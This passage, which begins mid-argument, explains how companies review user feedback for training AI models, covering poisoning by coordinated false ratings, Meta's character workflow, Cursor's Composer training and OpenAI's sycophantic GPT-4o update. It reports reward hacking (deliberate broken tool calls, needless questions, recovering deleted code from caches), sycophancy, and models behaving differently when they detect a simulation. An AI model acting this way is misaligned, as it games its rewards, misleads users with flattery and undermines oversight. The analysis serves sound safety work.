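The shortcut of comparing $q$ with $c/L$ also fails when a review costs more than the item is worth. If a medical correction needs a specialist who costs 20, the limit $c/L$ becomes 10%, and a correction with a 5% chance of being wrong qualifies for automatic training. Yet training on it has an expected value of 4.75 − 10 = −5.25. That is better than paying for the review, but rejecting the item is better than either.

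### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers let some wrong items through and reject some correct ones. Write $m$ for the share of wrong items they miss and $f$ for the share of correct items they reject. A review is then worth

$$(1-q)(1-f)\,v - q\,m\,L - c.$$

If both error rates are 10%, reviewing the medical correction with a 30% chance of being wrong goes from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 4.85, mostly because the 3% of items that are wrong and still get through do so much harm. Review is then the best choice only when the chance of being wrong is between about 1.4% and 10%, compared with 1% to 60% before. A company that sends all its doubtful medical corrections to moderately careful reviewers may do worse than one that discards them.

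Having a second person check whatever the first one accepts reduces the misses to 1% if their mistakes are independent. But it also discards more correct items and raises the average cost to 3.3, which still leaves a loss of about 1.1. Double review is worthwhile when the correction is more valuable. For example, if many people ask the same question and a correct answer is worth 20, single review yields a gain of 4.6 and double review yields 7.4.

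Two reviewers with the same training are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. A fluent, plausible wrong answer will probably persuade both. If it does, the company has paid for a second review that didn't catch the error.

### Checking items in groups

The rule assesses each item separately, so it is easy to defeat with many items that each seem to do little harm. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attack in which 200 false ratings concerned one subject. A filter would classify any one of those ratings as harmless. If a rating has a 2% chance of being wrong and would then do harm of 4, its expected harm is 0.08, far too little to justify a review that costs 2.

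But ratings that all support the same claim are likely to be right or wrong together, and training on 200 false ones could do far more than 200 times the harm of training on one. If it would do 2,000 units of harm and there is a 2% chance that the whole group is false, the expected harm is 40 units. Checking the claim once is then worthwhile even if the effort is equivalent to 10 units of harm. A single check can also settle all 200 items, which takes much less work per item than reading them one at a time.

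To find such groups, a developer has to compare what the items assert, since an attacker can easily vary the wording. An unusually large number of similar items is a reason to review them, not to reject them. When a spreadsheet program moves a menu, hundreds of honest users may report within a day that the model's instructions for finding it are wrong. Their reports look like a coordinated campaign, but a reviewer can confirm that they are correct by opening the program.

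### Auditing what nobody reviewed

Most feedback that goes into training automatically never reaches a person, so a developer should regularly check a random sample of it. If a fault affects a share $r$ of the items, the chance of finding at least one example among $n$ random items is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If a fault occurs once in a thousand items, a sample of 1,000 has only a 63% chance of containing an example. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 items. Reviewers may also miss the fault when they see it. If they recognize it four times out of five, they need a sample of about 3,700 for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

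An audit can also provide the missing estimate of $q$. If a reviewer checks 300 random medical corrections and finds no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, which was the limit for training on them automatically. This estimate can become outdated because the users and the model change, and an attacker could wait until the audit is over.

The sample has to be random. Reviewing only the items a filter flagged shows how often the filter was right to flag them, but not what it missed. Sampling each subject separately helps if the developer already knows where to look. For example, if tax questions make up 1% of the feedback and a tenth of them have a fault, a random sample of 29 tax questions has a 95% chance of including a faulty one. But a developer who doesn't know which of 100 equally common subjects has the fault would have to sample 29 items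 from each, or 2,900 in total, which is almost as many as before.

### How Meta sorts conversations with its AI characters

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* gives the fullest published account of such a workflow, used for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024.

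Filters first remove conversations for privacy or safety reasons. Another program then converts the remaining prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and thins out near-duplicates. Meta adjusts the sample so that at least 10% comes from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3%. The mix of languages and regions matches either real traffic or a chosen target.

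Removing some of the near-identical prompts keeps them from dominating the sample. It also hides how many people had the same problem, so a developer who wants that number should count the prompts before removing any.

The selected conversations then go to trained annotators, along with chats from Meta's own testers. The annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest response or responses. Depending on the task, they answer questions about quality, choose the more engaging of two responses, or rewrite a poor one. Some chat with a character themselves and judge each turn. Throughout development, annotators were asked whether the response wrongly refused a request and whether it repeated a stock phrase or pattern. Users almost never convey the first of these judgments through a heart or thumb.

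Meta also drops pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score responses by those features alone.

The annotators' preferences provide the main reward. Meta reasoned that it could control the quality and mix of the annotators' judgments, while signals from users stayed noisy despite extensive filtering. Its researchers tried to predict five user reactions to a response: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing a comment.

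They kept only the predictions of whether the user would continue and whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and used them to help select training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several candidate responses, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score is above a threshold.

The researchers give several reasons for not using these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers higher than questions. They also often pressed it at the end of a conversation, as they did with hearts. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could predict reactions well by recognizing the type of chat. It also gave too much weight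 to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Reviewers and training time are also limited, so Meta has to choose which prompts to use them on. Picking the prompts with the lowest average scores worked poorly because long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. Role-play and romance ended up with four times their proper share. Meta instead had the model write several responses to each prompt and picked the prompts whose scores varied widely, so that training could compare good responses with bad ones.

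Some problems required judgments collected specifically to fix them. The model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model was also biased towards English. Meta built training examples from these failures and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a deliberately hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### What the workflow achieved

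Meta compared each new version with the current one in week-long A/B tests, usually giving each 10% of traffic. It reports engagement breadth, which is based on how many days or other periods of the test a user was active in, and engagement depth, which is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions after the launch improved both measures, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

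These gains show that the workflow can make a product more engaging, which was Meta's goal. They aren't evidence that its answers became more accurate or better for users. They also don't show how much the annotators contributed, because each version changed several things at once. Generating images on request, for example, raised breadth by 1.7% on its own.

Other measures did improve. In chats with real users, the share of responses that wrongly refused a request fell from over 20% to under 5%. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. The annotators had labelled both faults directly, and clicks alone would probably not have revealed them.

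Version 12 was the failure, with breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9% in its A/B test. Before each release, Meta measures how often its reward models score the new version's responses higher than the old one's. For version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic did so in 70.7% of comparisons, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions, but one trained on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

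Meta says training had pushed the model towards responses that the user-traffic reward model scored too highly. Human review didn't prevent this, even though the reward model, as described, was trained on annotators' judgments of users' conversations rather than on clicks. Meta also cites version 12 as a reason for keeping predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning, but doesn't make clear whether those predictions contributed to the failure.

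Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60%, treats anything above 65% as a warning, and looks for disagreement between the two reward models. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and did well. The 65% threshold is based on one failure and may not suit other products. Comparing reward models trained on different data is easier to generalize, because a real improvement should usually show up in both models' scores.

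### How far annotators agree

To see how much disagreement among annotators matters, Meta had three people judge each pair of responses in a sample of user traffic. It then trained reward models on three versions of these judgments and tested each model twice, once against a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for each pair and once on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed. The table shows accuracy for the reward models that score one response at a time.

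| Training data | Test on one random verdict | Test on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this sample | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All verdicts, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random verdict per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The choice of training data made almost no difference, but the measured improvement depended on the test. Training seemed to barely help when the test used single verdicts, but it raised accuracy by about four points on pairs where annotators were unanimous. If annotators split two to one, even a model that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen verdict only two times in three, so a test full of such pairs can hide a real improvement.

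This suggests that teams can reduce the cost of review by getting one opinion on each training pair and saving repeated reviews for the test set. That should work when the mistakes are scattered. Meta's annotators were judging how engaging a response was, which is largely a matter of taste, and the researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. For pictures that a character offers without being asked, Meta required several reviewers to agree that the moment was right for a picture and that the description sent to the image generator was good.

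Annotators' judgments also go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of test pairs from that month's batch, but on only 57.2% from October's and 55.8% from November's. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy without harming performance on the old ones. Those figures are for conversations that annotators read. When annotators held the conversations themselves, the models did little better than chance on the batches that followed.

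The conversations used as prompts also become outdated. Meta trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% greater depth and 1.6% greater breadth. A company that plans to reuse one large round of human review for a year will probably get worse results than it expects.

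### Sending user flags to annotators

OpenAI took a different approach in 2023 to reduce factual errors in GPT-4. According to the GPT-4 report, the company collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, then gathered labelled comparisons and trained its reward models on them.

Here the user's flag only selects which answer people review, and the model learns from the labelled comparison. A mistaken flag therefore wastes a review instead of teaching the model a falsehood. If each review costs 2, a prankster who flags 1,000 correct answers costs the company 2,000 but doesn't change the model. If the reviewers can't tell which answer is true, however, a false flag may still affect the reward model.

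Flags also miss errors that users don't notice. Meta's broader sampling sends annotators some conversations that nobody complained about, but they then have to read many in which nothing went wrong. A company could split its review budget between flagged answers and a random sample, then compare their error rates. If the rates are similar, the flags aren't helping it find errors.

Google's reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were low in quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. Writing a good answer takes longer than choosing between two, but it helps when both are wrong.

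### Experts in specialist fields

Even a careful general annotator can't judge whether a drug dose is right. Looking it up helps, but the reviewer also has to know whether the source is current and whether it applies to the patient. In fields like medicine, law and engineering, a company may need specialists, whose time is expensive, to check users' corrections.

If a pharmacist's review costs 20, it isn't worthwhile for a correction worth 5, even if the correction is certainly right. Grouping corrections about the same fact can make a review worthwhile. Suppose a hundred people have asked about the same drug and fixing the answer is worth 50. If the correction has a 30% chance of being wrong, a review gains 15 on average after its cost. General reviewers can set aside complaints about tone and group the corrections by fact, so that the pharmacist answers each question only once.

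Careful checking can improve the training result, as it did with the database questions that Zhu and Kang corrected. A person could verify the answers to those questions by studying the database. A disputed diagnosis may have no verifiable answer, and two good doctors may disagree about it for good reasons.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also asked more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to make the model misbehave. The company then collected extra training data on some of the problems they found, such as requests for help with making dangerous chemicals. These experts were looking for new faults rather than reviewing user reports, but a company could have the same people do both.

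It is better to ask a pharmacist for the dose before showing them the user's version, just as it is better to ask doctors for their judgment before showing them a model's prediction, although this takes longer. If the pharmacist and the user disagree, the next step should be to find out why, since the user may have been describing a child or a country with different guidelines.

The training example should include the conditions under which the reviewer's verdict holds. A verdict that a dose is correct for adults with healthy kidneys becomes dangerous if the log keeps only "correct". The example should also include the date of the verdict, because guidelines change, and a correction that a specialist approved two years ago may be the error that users now report.

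## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an updated model

A company can judge every item of feedback correctly and still end up with a worse model. Reviewers and filters look at items one at a time, but training combines the effects of all the items. Suppose 10,000 users each prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and in 6,000 of those pairs the correct answer is also the more cheerful one. Training on the whole set also teaches the model to be cheerful, even though each pair is sound.

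Changes to the training recipe add up in the same way. In an invented example, a model starts by giving an honest reply half the time and a flattering one otherwise, and the penalty for drifting has weight $\beta = 0.1$. The main reward scores the honest reply 0.3 higher. The company wants to add three rewards that each score the flattering reply 0.12 higher.

| New rewards added | Honest reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
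|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| One | 0.18 | 14% |
| Two | 0.06 | 35% |
| Three | −0.06 | 65% |

If the company accepts up to 15% flattery, each new reward passes when tested alone, but with all three together the model flatters users most of the time. Only a test of the finished model would reveal this. Cursor and OpenAI have described how they test updated models and where the process went wrong.

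### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is the coding agent in Cursor's editor. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues explained how the company uses people's responses to the agent to train new versions of it:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Software converts those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward.
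4. The new version, or checkpoint, goes through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If no score has dropped significantly, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures come from the same kind of user behaviour as the rewards, so they show that the training worked as intended but are weaker evidence that the code got better.

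Gains this small take a lot of data to detect. If 10% of sessions contain a dissatisfied follow-up, a standard test needs about 140,000 sessions per version for an 80% chance of detecting a relative drop of 3.13%. A single five-hour update probably changes the rate by less than that. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on the test suite to catch a bad checkpoint, and A/B tests are better for comparing versions that are many updates apart.

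A developer who looks only for significant drops can also miss a slow decline. Releasing a checkpoint every five hours produces about 33 a week. If each one scores 0.1 points lower than the last, no single comparison will look alarming, but the model will lose more than 3 points in a week. The developer can catch this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's tests. One of them, CursorBench, takes its tasks from real sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task has a description of only 390 characters and requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public benchmarks. Separate tests check how the agent handles ambiguous requests and user interruptions, and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. Cursor runs these tests on a fixed copy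 of its production software so that the agent behaves as it would for a customer.

These tests use fixed tasks and scoring rules, so a checkpoint can't pass them just by pleasing users. But Cursor's engineers aren't typical of its customers, so CursorBench could miss a fault that mainly affects beginners.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and each call has to follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for the discarded examples.

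Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and an attempt discarded because of a broken call earns 0. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the agent scores better by making a broken call. Cursor's autocomplete has a similar option by design, since it can show nothing, but Composer's was an accident. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, but they don't explain how they discovered it.

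Discarding doubtful data can change what a model learns. If a company penalizes answers that draw clear complaints but discards unclear complaints, its model could learn to give answers that leave users unsure what to complain about.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognize as a problem, since a clarifying question is often the right response. Nothing in the reward reversed the habit, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change.

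### Whether real users make hacking harder to hide

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since there can be flaws in how the company collects the data, converts it into a signal and calculates the reward. But they argue that cheating is also less likely to go unnoticed. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack in effect alerts the company to a flaw.

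This is a good argument for faults that users can see, such as an agent that stops after a broken tool call and leaves the task unfinished. Live use also avoids a problem with simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment, and then behaves differently than it does with real users.

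Cursor's examples don't support the argument very well, though. Composer learned to ask needless questions while training on real users' responses. Cursor noticed the habit by tracking how often the agent edited code, which it could also have done in a simulation.

Cursor has since caught hacks in simulated tasks too. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case the agent recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found both hacks using AI agents as monitoring tools.

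Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. But a reward built from user feedback misses faults that users can't see or that they enjoy. To catch these, a company has to measure something other than the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in about a year. Each combined many small changes the company had tested separately. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI described its pre-release checks and how the April update had done on them.

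| Check | What happened with the April update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good results, but no release test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests, which can block a release | Mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| Conversations with in-house testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |

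The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, as the three invented rewards did. OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the update's changes may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

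The company favored the good test results over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test deserved less weight than it got, because it measured what users liked and so couldn't detect a flaw that users liked.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

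### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

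The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. According to three employees, the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy. This suggests that the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account indicates. OpenAI described a feeling that something was slightly off and said that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

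The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. In their account, feedback is more to blame than in the other, although giving feedback too much weight is one way to weaken the primary reward. OpenAI could have measured each change's contribution by retraining the model without that change, but neither account reports such a test.

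OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it had measured it by return visits, HH would have done well, because people came back to it more often.

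OpenAI made more specific promises in its account of 2 May. It would let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B results were good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs data, which it still called a useful signal.

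By August 2025 OpenAI was also training against sycophancy directly. For GPT-5, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

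These are large improvements, but training on a score makes it less useful as a test. If the same grader produces both the reward and the test result, the model may have learned to avoid only what that grader detects. OpenAI doesn't say how different the two graders were. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, although any behavior the grader fails to detect would be missing from those figures too.

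With GPT-5, OpenAI also began using user feedback to train a router, which sends each request to either a fast model or a slower, more careful one. The training is continuous and uses signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer, together with measured correctness.

### Keeping tests separate from approval

A developer can reduce the risk of training a model on its own test by setting aside some conversations and a grader that are never used to produce rewards. To test for sycophancy, people could write pairs of questions that differ only in the opinion the user expresses. If the model's assessment of a business plan is more favorable whenever the user claims to have written it, the model fails, even if users liked the answers.

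A separate test also has to affect the release decision. Averaging its score with the others would let high approval offset dishonesty, as adding rewards together can. A stop condition avoids this by halting the release if the model exceeds a preset limit, such as a maximum rate of flattery. After version 12 of its character model failed, Meta adopted a milder form of this, a limit on reward-model win rates that serves as a warning.

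Too many stop conditions cause false alarms. If a company checks 20 independent measures and a good model has a 5% chance of failing each one by luck, the model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The company can repeat a failed test on new data, but it should decide beforehand how many repeats to allow, because a faulty model that fails a test 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

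A stop condition is harder to write for a tester's feeling that something is off, but the company could still require the team to investigate that feeling before release. In OpenAI's case, a few hundred test conversations about users' own ideas and decisions might have been enough to confirm the testers' suspicion.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users first and expands only if the results are good. In its first statement on the update, OpenAI said that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If a fault seriously affects one user in 10,000, it would affect 50,000 people in a full release and 500 in a release to 1% of users.

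Releasing an update in stages helps only if the company measures the right things and waits long enough between stages. OpenAI first tried its update on a small group, but looked mainly at ratings, preferences and usage. The full release then took about a day, which left little time to discover harm that builds up over a week of conversations.

Public complaints quickly exposed the problem once everyone had the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one user who mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal and was told the idea had potential. Small tests may produce fewer such complaints, since participants often don't know they have a new version and can't easily compare experiences. A company could make up for this by telling some volunteers what has changed and asking them to look for faults. OpenAI's planned early testing might do this, though volunteers who enjoy trying new models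 may not resemble the people most at risk.

### Saved versions and labelled feedback

To withdraw a model, a company needs a saved copy of the previous weights and of the system prompt, tools and other software used with them, because the same weights can behave differently in a new setting. Changing only the prompt is faster, as OpenAI found that Sunday night, but OpenAI notes that this has a more limited effect than further training.

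While training Composer 2, Cursor saved the weights after each step and labelled groups of the model's attempts with the version that had produced them. The main purpose was to resume training after a hardware failure. Keeping similar records for user feedback would also help after a bad release.

Suppose a company trains on the last 30 days of ratings, and a sycophantic model was in use for three of those days. If use was steady, about a tenth of the ratings are reactions to that model, and users gave many of the thumbs-up for flattery. If each rating is labelled with the model version, the company can leave those ratings out of training and keep the complaints as test cases. If it restores the old weights but then trains on the full log, it may make the model sycophantic again.

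The labels should include the system prompt as well as the weights. OpenAI changed the prompt a day before it began restoring the earlier model, so ratings from before and after that change apply to different behaviour, even though the weights were the same.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an old model doesn't reverse what people did while using the new one. Someone may have quit a job, sent an angry message or stopped taking medicine on its advice. If the assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations, they may still describe a weak business plan as brilliant, and the restored model will read them. The company would have to find and correct such notes separately.

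A model's outputs can also end up in another model's training data. According to *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers and agents in Cursor. If a faulty checkpoint of Composer had produced some of those interactions, restoring an earlier version of Composer wouldn't remove their influence on Grok.

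The older version may have faults of its own, as GG did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. They don't attribute these cases to HH alone. OpenAI's leaders had begun receiving strange emails from users in March, before HH's release, and GG remained the default model after the rollback.

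### Planned changes to medical software

In the United States, manufacturers generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for specific changes in advance. They can then update the device's AI software without a new application for each change in the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

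The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks, separately and in combination. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. If the original software catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points, the manufacturer can't release a version under the plan that catches only 85%, however many false alarms it removes.

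Much of this guidance would also make sense for a chatbot. It recommends keeping test data from the model's developers and comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which would reveal a slow decline. It asks how the manufacturer will prevent people from maliciously adding or deleting training data, and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if the cause is found to be unrelated to the plan.

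When clinicians' judgments serve as the correct answers, the guidance also includes the question of whether their mistakes are independent of the software's. If clinicians deferred to the software, their mistakes would tend to coincide with its mistakes.

The guidance also asks whether the manufacturer will use the updated model to reanalyze data from patients whom an earlier version assessed, and how it will tell those patients about differences that matter for their care. Reanalyzing the data goes further than a rollback because it could lead a doctor to reconsider a diagnosis that the old version got wrong.

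The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much those updates can change the model. But it recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to update the model on whatever feedback doctors give would probably be too vague. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan can face legal action, including seizure of its devices.

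The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, and it keeps the same three parts. Few manufacturers use such plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. The FDA's priorities for 2026 included finalizing guidance on change plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

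### European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has similar provisions for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

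Under Article 43, whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA takes a similar approach but reviews each plan itself, while under the Act the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out their own assessments.

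These requirements don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into products.

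A chat assistant or code editor isn't high-risk under the Act just because it learns from its users. But if a company used a cycle like Composer's, with a new checkpoint every five hours, for software that ranks job applicants, each checkpoint would have to stay within the changes the company had documented in advance. A checkpoint that went substantially beyond them would need a new assessment before release.
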